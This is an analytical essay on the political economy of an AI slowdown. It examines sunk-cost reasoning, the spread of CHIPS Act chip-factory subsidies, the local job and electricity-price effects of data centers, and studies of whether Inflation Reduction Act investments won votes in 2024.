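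Later results are mixed. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 on people's dislike of waste and reproduced the results of two. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* records three failed attempts by another researcher to reproduce a 2009 finding about sunk effort. However, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) found that when continuing required a lot of additional work, participants were more likely to carry on if they had already put in more effort. The sunk-cost effect seems to be real in some settings, but its size and causes remain uncertain.

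### From students to governments

Politicians use sunk-cost arguments. In 1981, when Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton said that ending a project with $1.1 billion already invested would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators who defended the waterway may have had other motives, but Denton presumably expected the argument to persuade people.

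Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to exploit this reasoning. The executive said the industry should start building before its opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the license there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". That strategy could work even on a perfectly rational government, since finishing a nearly complete plant costs much less than building a new one.

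Experiments on students are weak evidence of how often governments continue bad projects. The students had nothing at stake in the imaginary airline and answered alone, in a few minutes. A government has budget officials and opposition parties who can point out that the money can't be recovered, but also ministers who may lose office if they admit to wasting it. In an experiment by Staw that Arkes and Blumer describe, business students put more money into a failing choice when they felt responsible for it. If the same is true in politics, a new government should find it easier to cancel its predecessor's project than its own.

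The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that convincing cases of the sunk cost fallacy usually involve organizations and probably have causes such as competition rather than psychology. The fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the airliner, but national prestige was another reason to keep building the plane. The experiments do suggest that voters may find "we have already spent so much" persuasive, and the argument would then be useful to a lobby whose real concern is its future income.

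Honoring sunk costs can also be rational. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) gives three reasons: past spending may carry information, a reversal may damage a reputation, and people have limited money and time. A government that cancels a half-built fab may have to offer the next company better terms, because that company will fear the same treatment. This is a future cost, so it belongs in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

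If investors stop trusting the government, the public suffers, while looking foolish harms the minister personally, and the minister may spend public money to avoid it. Concern for reputation could also favor a slowdown, because a government that had publicly promised to halt any AI project that failed a safety test would lose credibility by letting such a project continue.

### How long AI investment stays large

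An owner has less to lose from a slowdown as its equipment ages. AI chips age quickly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In January 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development, but Meta raised its estimate for certain servers to five and a half years. These are accounting estimates, and a chip can keep earning money after its book value reaches zero. Buildings last far longer. US tax law spreads the cost of a commercial building over 39 years, and power lines often stay in use for decades.

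Suppose a data center costs 100, with 60 spent on chips that last five years and 40 on a building and power connections that last 40 years. If each part loses value evenly, the whole is worth 61 after three years and 35 after five. The remaining value is then in the building and power connections, which last longer than the chips but are also easier to reuse, since the building can hold other computers and the power lines can serve other customers.

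A slowdown would therefore leave fewer stranded assets if it gave owners time to use up their chips. A stranded asset is one that loses its value before the end of its planned life because policy or demand changed. If chips last five years, a cap on new ones announced three years ahead would take effect when most of today's chips were near the end of their lives. But companies keep buying chips. If a company replaces a fifth of its chips every year, its fleet is always about half used up on average, and a company that is expanding has a newer fleet and more to lose.

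A cap could even raise the value of existing chips. Chips lose value mainly because better ones replace them. If a government restricted new chips but let the old ones run, owners of the old chips would have less competition and might come to like the rule. Chipmakers would bear more of the loss, because their income depends on selling new chips.

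## Where chip factory subsidies go and who benefits

The US government subsidizes several of the largest chipmakers. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress set aside $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip factories in the United States. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The awards created a small constituency, concentrated in a few places, with a lot of money at stake.

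Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but no final award in June 2026. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had final awards by mid-July, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO audits federal programs for Congress. The other ten companies were still waiting for about $1.3 billion, more than half of it for the chipmaker Wolfspeed. The department had also made awards to three metals or magnet companies that were not among the 12. By then the program covered 24 companies and 49 projects.

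### Who got the awards

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) lists the awards in force in July 2025. Four companies held 84 percent of the grants and loans, and the largest recipient was the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

| Company | Grants and loans ($ billion) | Share of total | Places with a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 11.6 | 31.7% | 1 |
| Intel | 7.9 | 21.6% | 4 |
| Micron | 6.4 | 17.7% | 3 |
| Samsung | 4.7 | 13.0% | 2 |
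| The other 15 companies | 5.8 | 16.0% | 18 |

Arizona, Texas and New York had half of the projects and almost three-quarters of the money for facilities. Arizona alone had about 44 percent, mostly for TSMC's three fabs in Phoenix. The Commerce Department wanted some concentration because it aimed to create at least two large clusters of fabs for the most advanced processors. Clusters make economic sense because suppliers and skilled workers gather around existing fabs, but they leave most members of Congress with no local factory to defend.

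The 40 projects were in 28 towns or counties. Even if each were in a different congressional district, only 28 of the 435 House districts, or 6 percent, would host a project. Workers commute, so neighboring districts benefit too, but even if each place benefited three districts, the total would be under a fifth. The nine newer projects could raise the number of host districts to 37 at most.

Coverage is much wider in the Senate, because the 49 projects are in 23 states, which elect 46 senators. Forty-one senators can block most bills, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority. Some states also have far more at stake than others. Micron's two planned fabs in New York have awards of $3.4 billion, while New Hampshire's only project has $35.5 million.

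Defense contractors often spread their work more widely than chipmakers do. Lockheed Martin has long advertised that its F-35 fighter has suppliers in more than 40 states. An aircraft manufacturer can buy thousands of parts from firms in many districts, whereas most of the money in a fab goes into one site. Fabs also buy chemicals, gases and machines, so their suppliers could widen the constituency, but only five of the first 40 projects involved materials or equipment. The New Hampshire chip grant also supports the F-35, because it will help BAE Systems quadruple its output of chips for that fighter and other military programs, according to *CHIPS Program Office Awards* (2024), a page kept by NIST, which runs the grants.

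A few places got most of the money, but small grants reached many more. Brookings' *Sizing and seizing Washington’s $40 billion down payment on place-based industrial policy* examined 13 federal programs that had awarded nearly $41 billion by September 2024, four-fifths of it from the CHIPS factory program. Of the country's 590 labor markets, 169 received some money, and 72 percent of Americans live in those 169. Ten labor markets got 78 percent of the total, while many of the others got only a planning grant, typically of $100,000 to $1 million. None of the semiconductor money went to the fifth of labor markets with the worst employment problems.

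The CHIPS Act passed the House with 243 votes, more than eight times the number of districts that could have hosted one of the first 40 projects, so most supporters' districts got none of them. Many supporters were worried about chip shortages and competition from China, and they didn't know yet where the money would go. Companies later filed 692 statements of intent to apply for the main round of grants, according to *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, by Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025). A member who could hope for a factory in 2022 might have known by 2025 that none was coming. Competitive grants may therefore have their broadest support before the government picks the winners.

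### Hiring before the law passed

Erten and colleagues also produced one of the first careful estimates of how many jobs the act created. They had no recent data on individual factories, so they used quarterly county employment figures from 2015 to early 2025. They ran two difference-in-differences comparisons, one for all counties that already had a semiconductor facility and a narrower one for counties that already had a fab.

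| | Counties with any semiconductor facility | Counties with a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Number of counties | 149 | 83 |
| Compared with | 752 counties with other high-tech employers | 66 counties with semiconductor facilities but no fab |
| Extra semiconductor jobs per county | 110 | 180 |
| Extra construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
| National total, semiconductor jobs | 16,390 | 14,940 |
| National total, construction and other related jobs | 30,694 | 15,106 |

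The national totals, calculated by multiplying the gain per county by the number of counties, together suggest that the act created roughly 30,000 to 45,000 jobs. Most of the related jobs are in construction and may end when the building work does. For suppliers, one comparison shows a gain and the other shows a small, statistically insignificant loss.

Almost all the semiconductor hiring happened before the act became law. Chipmakers' share prices jumped in May 2021, the day after Senator Chuck Schumer filed an earlier version of the bill, which the Senate passed that June by 68 votes to 32. Employment in the affected counties rose over the next five quarters and leveled off at about the time President Biden signed the final act in August 2022. In November 2021 the head of SkyWater, a Minnesota chipmaker, told investors that the company was confident the bill would pass, and SkyWater added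 100 jobs at about that time. In August 2026, NIST still listed SkyWater's $16 million grant as a proposal.

In Coate and Morris's model, the firm moves only once it has the subsidy, but these companies seem to have moved when they thought a subsidy was likely, which gave them a stake in the bill while Congress was still debating it. The expectation of a subsidy could therefore help the subsidy become law.

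The hiring may have had another cause. In a comment published with the study, the economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich points out that the comparison counties had almost no semiconductor jobs to begin with. Subtracting their change in employment therefore removes almost nothing, and the method comes close to a before-and-after comparison. The worldwide chip shortage in 2021 could have led both companies to hire and Congress to act. Employment in Germany's chip industry followed a similar path once he removed jumps caused by factories being reclassified.

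Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute by late 2020, about six months before the hiring began, and that Canada had no similar rise. They also compared counties that later won awards with semiconductor counties that did not, and found a smaller increase. The act probably caused some of the hiring, but how much is uncertain.

The gains were also short-lived. US semiconductor employment rose from about 185,000 before the first bill to about 203,000 after the act became law. It then fell to around 190,000 by early 2025, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026). In another published comment, the economist Pinelopi Goldberg notes that the fall coincided with layoffs at Intel, one of the main subsidy recipients.

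In May 2021, the semiconductor industry's trade association forecast that federal support would create 42,000 jobs in the industry itself. The study's estimates come to a little over a third of that, even before subtracting the later losses. The shortfall does not yet show that the forecast was wrong, because most of the new fabs have not opened and the study leaves out counties that had no semiconductor facility before.

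Few residents would have noticed the gains so far. The average county with a semiconductor facility had about 307,000 jobs in total, so 110 extra jobs is about one in 2,800. The study found no reliable effect on total employment in these counties. A new fab in a smaller place could be much easier to notice, but only after it starts hiring.

### Benefits that arrive years later

Samsung announced in November 2021 that it would build a chip factory in Taylor, Texas, and start production in 2024. In December 2023 it postponed full-scale production to 2025. Some trade reports said Samsung was pressing the government to pay out the subsidies faster. Micron planned to open its first factory in Clay, New York, in 2028, but in November 2025 it delayed the opening to the third quarter of 2030. County officials blamed shortages of labor and supplies. The Congressional Research Service reports that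 Intel's factory in Ohio has slipped from 2026 to 2030 as the company looks for customers.

Micron poured the first concrete for its New York fab in July 2026, more than a quarter ahead of the original schedule (Obando, 2026, *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab*). But it still expects to make its first wafers there in 2030 (*Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool*, 2026). By then Americans will have voted in four House elections and two presidential elections since the CHIPS Act became law. The people who will work in the fab can't defend their jobs in any of those elections, because most of the jobs won't exist yet. Construction workers arrive sooner, but many of them will move on to other sites.

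Because a chip factory's local harms come before its benefits, it can have organized opponents years before it has a permanent workforce. Micron's plans involve filling in more than 200 acres of wetlands, and the project has faced legal challenges since work began in January 2026. In Peoria, Arizona, Amkor moved the site of a planned chip-packaging plant after residents feared it would pollute their water. The city attributed the move to market demand and a larger project, but one news report said the residents' objections were part of the reason.

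Politicians try to make up for the delay by claiming credit early. When Micron poured the concrete, Schumer said the CHIPS Act had sealed the deal and the project would create more than 50,000 jobs (Oswego County Today, *Schumer Celebrates Micron’s First Concrete Pour As Another Major Step Forward*, 2026). That is about a quarter of the US semiconductor workforce, so most of the jobs would presumably be outside Micron.

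Delay also leaves more money for a later government to cancel. Companies generally pay for the work themselves and claim the grant when they reach a milestone. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in grants, GAO found.

With government support, TSMC finished a fab for older types of chip in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2024 and is now building a more advanced one next door. Local authorities and colleges have set up training programs for both. The benefits are as concentrated as in Phoenix or Clay, but people in Kumamoto can already see a working factory, which may make the second one easier to defend.

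### Who is paid and who will organize

Spending records show which companies the government pays, how much and where, but not who will organize to defend the program. The CHIPS Act also provided $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion of it to Natcast, a nonprofit that was setting up a national research center and had 200 companies and universities as members. In August 2025 the department canceled the award, arguing that the previous administration had set up Natcast illegally. Natcast laid off all its staff the next month. According to GAO, the department canceled $7.8 billion in research awards in total, including Natcast's.

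The factory awards fared much better than the research center. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to "get rid of" the act, but by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had not identified any factory award that the government had publicly withdrawn or reduced. This fits Coate and Morris's prediction that policies last longer where firms have sunk money because of them. The chipmakers had begun building fabs, while the research center was still mostly a plan. But the department also had a legal argument against Natcast, and its agreements with chipmakers may have been harder to break.

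A company has less reason to defend a grant program once it has received its full grant, unlike a pensioner, who expects another check next month. Intel had received its full $7.9 billion by April 2026, after the government took a stake in the company. The other recipients had received less than a quarter of their grants, so for now they have more reason than Intel to protect the program.

Some beneficiaries don't appear in the award records. Chipmakers that never won a grant can still claim a separate tax credit, which Congress raised from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. Construction unions are also missing from the records. In 2023, when TSMC wanted to bring workers from Taiwan to finish its first Phoenix fab, an Arizona council of building unions objected. The two sides reached an agreement that December, which reportedly included TSMC's support for a training program. The unions had a stake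 in the project and were already organized, but they used their influence to bargain with the company rather than to defend its subsidy.

About four-fifths of the grant money went to projects for the most advanced processors and memory chips. AI data centers buy these chips in large numbers, so the recipients have reason to care about a slowdown of AI. TSMC has reportedly moved up production at its second Phoenix fab from 2028 to 2027, and an executive cited demand from AI customers. Micron cited similar demand when it raised its planned US investment to more than $250 billion through 2035 (Chen 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). The federal awards cover a median of 14 percent of a project's cost, so these companies are risking far more of their own money than the government's.

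## How many jobs data centers create

A large data center needs many workers during construction and few afterwards. Companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build hyperscale campuses, groups of very large data centers for their own cloud and AI services. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, estimate that a typical campus costs $500 million to $2 billion and has 50 to 200 operations staff on site.

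Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, is larger. It cost more than $2.5 billion, employed more than 1,300 construction workers at the peak and has created more than 300 permanent jobs, according to an excerpt from Bahar and Wright in a trade magazine. The cost and the job count are both minimums, so the ratio is approximate:

300 / 2.5 = 120 permanent jobs per $1 billion

AI campuses probably create fewer jobs per dollar because so much of the money goes into chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If the campus employed 200 people, it would provide about 24 permanent jobs per $1 billion.

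Industry forecasts are often much higher. *Data Centers* (2026) describes a study, commissioned by two companies, in which the Brazilian consultancy FGV Projetos predicted that a 100-megawatt AI data center would sustain 1,860 permanent jobs. The forecast relies on an input-output model, which assumes that each dollar of local spending supports a fixed number of jobs. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that such models can add up direct jobs in building and running the center, indirect jobs at its suppliers, and induced jobs supported by all these workers' spending. The totals are gross, so if an electrician leaves another local employer to work at the data center, the model counts a new job.

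### Three studies of local employment

To measure the net gain in jobs, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the data center. Companies look for places with power, land and fiber-optic cable, and many of those places were growing anyway. In Bahar and Wright's data, employment in counties that later got a large data center grew by 13.6 percent between 2003 and 2007, compared with 7.8 percent in other counties.

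Their first version, from May 2026, covered 93 counties. They compared each one with a weighted mix of counties that had followed the same employment path but never got a large data center. Six years after a county's first large data center opened, total private employment was 4 to 5 percent higher than in the comparison group, a difference of about 4,400 jobs in the median county.

Bahar and Wright have since revised this sharply downward. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* covers about 1,500 facilities, roughly twice as many as before. It also uses a new comparison group, places where a company announced a data center and then canceled it. These places had presumably passed the same checks on land and power, so they should resemble the places where companies did build. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications,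 but both industries are small, so this comes to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county.

The estimate of 4,400 jobs covers all private employment, while the estimate of 100 to 200 seems to cover only data processing and telecommunications, so the two are not directly comparable. The closest equivalent in the first version was about 500 extra jobs in the information sector, which is broader than those two industries. Even on that comparison, the estimate fell by more than half.

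The new comparison group has weaknesses too. It contains only 52 canceled projects, and companies don't cancel at random. If they tended to withdraw from places where the economy was weakening, the comparison would still overstate how many jobs data centers create.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift-share design, which predicts each county's data center growth from a feature the county had long ago (the share) and the industry's growth in other countries (the shift). Suppose two counties are alike except that one lies near a long-distance fiber-optic line. When demand for data centers rises worldwide, the county near the line should get more of them, however its own economy is doing. If its employment then grows faster, the researchers attribute the difference to data centers.

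The May 2026 version used two such predictors. One combined a county's distance from a fiber hub with the growth of data center revenue in China. The other combined the county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980 with growth in the rest of the world outside the United States. By 2020, a county with about 2.7 times as much cumulative data center revenue as another had 3.9 percent more jobs in total and about 29 percent more in data processing. In comparisons limited to counties in the same state, the effect on total employment fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

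This method works only if the old feature affected later growth through data centers alone. That is hard to believe of the college measure, which accounted for most of the predictive power, because educated cities had many other reasons to grow after 1995. The method also implies that having any data center raised a county's employment by nearly a fifth, although data processing accounts for less than 1 percent of county jobs. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both predictors with historical measures of where fiber was cheap to lay and where a data center could connect to it. The new predictor is more credible because it is unrelated to how counties were doing before the data center boom. They still find a positive effect on total employment.

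In the third study, *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, Yue and Zeng (2026) used difference-in-differences to compare counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer term. Metropolitan counties gained 4.1 percent, and less populous counties gained almost nothing. According to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, cities already have the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs, while rural data centers often bring in specialized services from outside the county.

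| Study | Local employment | Wages | House prices | Electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, first version | Up 4–5% | Up about 3% | No clear change | – |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | Up 100–200 jobs in a typical county | No change | Up 2–5% | – |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Up 3.9% when data center revenue is 2.7 times higher | Total wages up 5.9% | Up by 18% of their 1995 level | Up, but not in comparisons within states |
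| Yue and Zeng | Up about 3.5% | Up about 5% | – | Up about 5% |

### Why the estimates differ

In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5 percent gain is 3,500 jobs, at least 17 times Bahar and Wright's revised figure. The gap is partly due to differences in what the studies measure. Yue and Zeng track all local employment after a county's first data center, and many counties later attract others. Alvarez and colleagues measure the growth of a county's whole industry over 25 years.

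The larger estimates are still hard to explain by data centers alone. Earlier research cited by Bahar and Wright suggests that each high-tech job supports about 2.5 others nearby. A campus with 200 staff would then account for about 700 jobs, including its own. To reach 3,500, a county would need several campuses, years of continuous construction, or growth that the data center did not cause. The comparison with canceled projects is the most direct attempt to exclude growth from other causes, so I put more weight on the revised figure, at least for jobs close to the industry.

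According to Bahar and Wright, the economist Michael Hicks, who describes research on Texas in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, also found no measurable effect on total county employment. None of the three main studies uses employment data after 2024, so they provide little evidence about the largest AI campuses.

A gain of 100 to 200 jobs is similar to the 110 semiconductor jobs per county that Erten and colleagues found after the first CHIPS bill. Most residents would not notice it, and those who did might not connect it with a tax break.

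### What the tax breaks cost

Bahar and Wright report that at least 35 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, exempts them from sales tax. The exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Brookings. The state legislature's auditors calculate that it returns 22 cents in state revenue for every dollar it costs (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). If that rate applied in 2025, the net loss was about $1.25 billion. In June 2026, legislators kept the exemption but agreed on a new, capped tax on the industry's power use (Aton, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, 2026).

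Brookings found that state incentives amount to only about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, compared with 62 percent in counties with colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other companies. Companies choose hyperscale sites mainly for power, land and fiber, so most would probably build without the incentive. Coate and Morris's mechanism does not operate in those cases. Subsidies may matter more to decisions about colocation centers, although these create fewer jobs.

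Two percent of a $1 billion campus is $20 million. If the campus had as many permanent jobs per dollar as Meta's in Nebraska, the $20 million would come to about $167,000 per job.

A sales-tax exemption can be worth more than 2 percent of an AI campus's cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion example includes about $5.5 billion of computing equipment. At a 5 percent tax rate, the exemption would save the owner about $270 million, and it would save the owner money again each time the chips were replaced. The owner keeps benefiting for as long as it buys equipment, whereas a chipmaker that has received its full grant has little left to defend.

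### Builders, property owners and local treasuries

Construction companies and their workers gain earlier and more visibly than permanent staff. Their work can also last longer than one building project, because developers often build a data center campus in phases over many years. Other construction work has become scarcer. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reports that US spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent in a year, after adjusting for costs, and that factory construction fell by 22 percent. The building trades therefore have more reason to defend data centers than they would in a general construction boom.

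Homeowners gain if home prices rise. An increase of 2 to 5 percent on a $300,000 house is worth $6,000 to $15,000, and far more people own homes in a typical county than work in its data centers. But the gain comes over years and homeowners can easily attribute it to something else, while renters and first-time buyers pay more. A farmer who sells the land for a campus may make a much larger profit and know where it came from, but has no financial stake in the project once the sale closes.

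Local governments have a more lasting interest. A hyperscale campus can become one of a county's largest taxpayers, and a county that uses the money to hire teachers needs it again the next year. Brookings' work on rural communities found that how much a county receives depends on the project, state policy and the deal it negotiates, and that developers often have the stronger position. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment reduces state revenue, but the host county can collect property tax from the same campus, so county officials may defend the exemption even if state budget officials would like to end it.

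### Electricity bills

Utilities gain a large customer and a reason to build new lines and power plants, on which regulators usually let them earn a return. Whether households pay more as a result is disputed. Data center capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160 percent from 2019 to 2024, and *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that this growth lowered average residential electricity prices there by about 6 percent. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund.

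Their explanation is that much of the cost of a power system is fixed. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and customers use 1 billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour then has to cover 10 cents of that cost. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the grid has spare capacity, that falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to build expensive new capacity instead, prices can rise.

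To separate cause from coincidence, Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway proposed for each state in 1947. That length predicts where data centers were built only fairly weakly, though their statistical test allows for this. They also warn that shortages of new supply could reverse the result.

There are signs that this has begun. On PJM, a regional grid that serves 65 million people, the cost of power supply rose almost sevenfold within a year, to $14.7 billion, and Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centers. Yue and Zeng estimate a 5 percent price rise, but they could use only places where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, and they are less sure of this estimate than of their employment results. Alvarez and colleagues find in their revised study that price increases appear later than employment gains. Data centers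 may therefore lower bills while the grid has spare capacity and raise them once it runs out. If so, their effect on bills over the past decade is a poor guide to their effect over the next.

Higher bills affect every household in the area, including the great majority with no connection to the data center. They are also much easier to notice than a gain of 100 jobs.

### Shareholders and lenders

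The largest gains so far have gone to shareholders. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimates that households' holdings in seven large technology companies grew by $3.8 trillion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Most of this wealth belongs to people who were already well off, because share ownership is concentrated among the affluent (Axios, *JPMorgan*, 2025).

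The effect on the wider economy is much smaller than the spending suggests. Furman simulated it with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, data center investment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. In the simulation, the construction boom raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. With added spending by people whose shares had gained value, the total GDP gain was about 0.6 percent, and unemployment fell by about 0.3 percentage points.

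In a labor force of roughly 170 million, that is about half a million people, far more than all the operations staff in data centers. But they work in shops, restaurants and offices across the country, and hardly any of them could trace their job to AI investment, so they are unlikely to organize to defend it.

Losses might be easier to trace than gains. If share prices fell the day after a government announced a cap on AI, investors would know whom to blame, even if they had never credited anyone for the earlier gains. In Furman's simulation, if the boom ends and the stock gains disappear, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, well short of a recession. This is one model's estimate, and a crash could do more damage.

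Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections that five large technology companies will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which is more than their operations bring in. They increasingly rely on banks, private credit funds and infrastructure investors for funding. A slowdown would therefore also threaten financial institutions that have no particular interest in AI beyond getting their loans repaid.

### Jobs that depend on using AI

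Data centers also support work elsewhere. *Data Centers* argues that they should not be judged by how many people work on site, because their main purpose is to supply computing power to the rest of the economy. If many businesses came to rely on AI, the employees of those businesses could become a much larger constituency than the people who build and run data centers.

So far there is little evidence of such a group. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that businesses are adopting AI quickly but that most use it lightly or not at all. The effects on employment are small and mixed. AI seems to be affecting some early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. People who lose work to AI would have a reason to support a slowdown.

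Workers who rely on AI may not oppose every kind of slowdown. Under Barnett's preferred ban on larger training runs, an accountant could keep using today's AI, but a salesperson at an AI company could lose their job because their income depends on a better model next year.

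## Whether voters reward local investment

The closest recent test of whether subsidized investment creates loyal voters is the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate law that Democrats passed in August 2022 without Republican support. It gave private companies tax credits to build solar farms, wind farms and factories, much as other tax breaks now support chip plants and data centers. The credits for clean electricity and manufacturing were expected to cost $198 billion over ten years.

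The law's designers had policy feedback in mind when they put the benefits first and avoided imposing costs that might provoke a backlash. Companies earned larger credits if they paid prevailing wages and trained apprentices, or built in places that had depended on coal, oil or gas. Much of the money went to Republican and swing states, where jobs might win over people who cared little about the climate.

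In 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of the law. The repeal alone doesn't show that voters were indifferent, because Congress may have ignored their views. Researchers have since looked separately at whether people noticed the projects, whom they credited and how they voted.

### Who noticed, and whom they credited

*Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) draws on a 2024 online survey of 5,026 American adults. The researchers asked respondents whether their community had received any clean energy investment in the past year, and used ZIP codes to measure how far each person lived from the nearest new project. They compared people within the same state, adjusting for differences such as local unemployment and past votes.

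About 27 percent of people had noticed a project. The fifth of people living nearest to a new solar or wind farm were 6.6 percentage points more likely to have noticed one than the fifth living farthest away. For factories already in operation, the difference was 6.3 points, though this result is less certain. But people near projects were no more likely to hold President Biden responsible for them. The surveys could have missed a small effect, but they rule out one larger than about 7 points.

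Two of the three surveys asked who was responsible for clean energy investment in the respondent's state. Governors got the most credit, with 49 percent calling them "extremely" or "very" responsible, compared with 41 percent for Biden. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that Democrats credited the two about equally (55 percent for governors and 53 percent for Biden), while Republicans credited governors far more (46 and 31 percent). The question's wording may have favored governors, which could explain part of the eight-point gap, but not why living near a project made no difference to how much credit Biden got.

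People may have credited governors because they heard from governors more often. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 clean-energy factories from August 2022 to December 2024. Governors commented on about two-thirds of the factories, and the Biden administration on about half. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the factories in their states and never credited Biden. When Biden's officials commented, they mentioned the 2021 bipartisan infrastructure law more often than the climate law. Companies, which have to work with both parties, thanked a wide range of politicians.

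These figures can't show whether more speeches by Biden would have helped. Fesenfeld and Maissen (2026), in *The Electoral Effects of Green Industrial Policies*, registered an experiment that could help answer this. They planned to show some of 6,000 people a neutral news article about a project in their state and others a partisan one, then ask who was responsible and how they would vote.

In 2023 Gazmararian visited Weirton, an old steel town in West Virginia that was getting a new battery plant. In an interview for Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden’s Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian recalls that nobody there knew the federal law had played a role. One local politician, pressed on who was responsible, laughed and named the governor's dog, which attended ribbon cuttings. The governor could claim some credit, because West Virginia had also offered the company incentives. But voters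 who credit the governor for the plant have little reason to punish a member of Congress for repealing a federal tax credit.

### Votes in 2024

Most studies find that living near a project brought few extra votes for Kamala Harris, who replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, as we would expect if it didn't lead people to credit Biden. In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared voters in counties that gained clean-energy factories under Biden with voters in similar counties that did not. They ran the comparison in nine ways and detected no effect in any of them. Miao, Finnegan and Andersson (2026), in *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth*, looked at elections for Congress and governor as well, and found no consistent reward or punishment. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* puts the gain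 from announced factories at 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

*Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, by the Center for American Progress, is slightly more positive. The Center, a progressive think tank, counted projects under three laws: the climate law, the CHIPS Act and the infrastructure law. Each additional project in a county went with a gain of 0.028 percentage points for Harris over Biden's result in 2020. The median county had four projects:

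4 × 0.028 = 0.11 percentage points

At that rate, a county would need about 36 projects to move one point. The Center supports this kind of spending, so it had no obvious motive to make the effect look small. But its lists of projects were incomplete and didn't show which ones had started. Counties that attracted many projects may also have been moving toward the Democrats for reasons the Center's controls didn't account for.

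Two studies examine the bonus credit for "energy communities", places with a history of fossil fuel jobs or tax revenue and unemployment at or above the national average. Places near closed coal mines or power plants could also qualify. *Unrequited Love* uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just above and just below a cutoff because they should otherwise be similar. The bonus seems to have lost the Democrats about 0.4 points. In a World Bank paper, *Is Place-Based Green Industrial Policy Effective?*, Keuzenkamp, Mazza and colleagues (2026) found that the bonus more than doubled the chance of a solar project but created few jobs. They estimate that it cost the government about $276,000 per job vacancy created. They found no effect on votes in the Rust Belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes. They put less weight on their national comparison because energy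 communities already voted differently before the law.

In *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, Pike (2025) finds a larger effect, but only in some places. Pike compared counties where companies had at least begun building with counties where they had only announced a project. This is a fairer comparison than most, because companies had chosen both sets of counties. Pike found no clear effect overall. But in about a third of the counties, industry was threatened both by import competition and by climate policy that might make its high carbon emissions expensive. In those counties, investment moved the vote 2 to 3 points toward the Democrats.

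| Study | What it compares | Effect on the Democratic vote in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinman Center | Counties with and without new clean-energy factories | None detectable |
| Miao and colleagues | Counties with and without investment due to the climate law | No consistent effect |
| *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* | Counties with and without announced factories | Up 0.15 points, not statistically significant |
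| Center for American Progress | Counties with more and fewer announced projects under three laws | Up 0.11 points in the median county |
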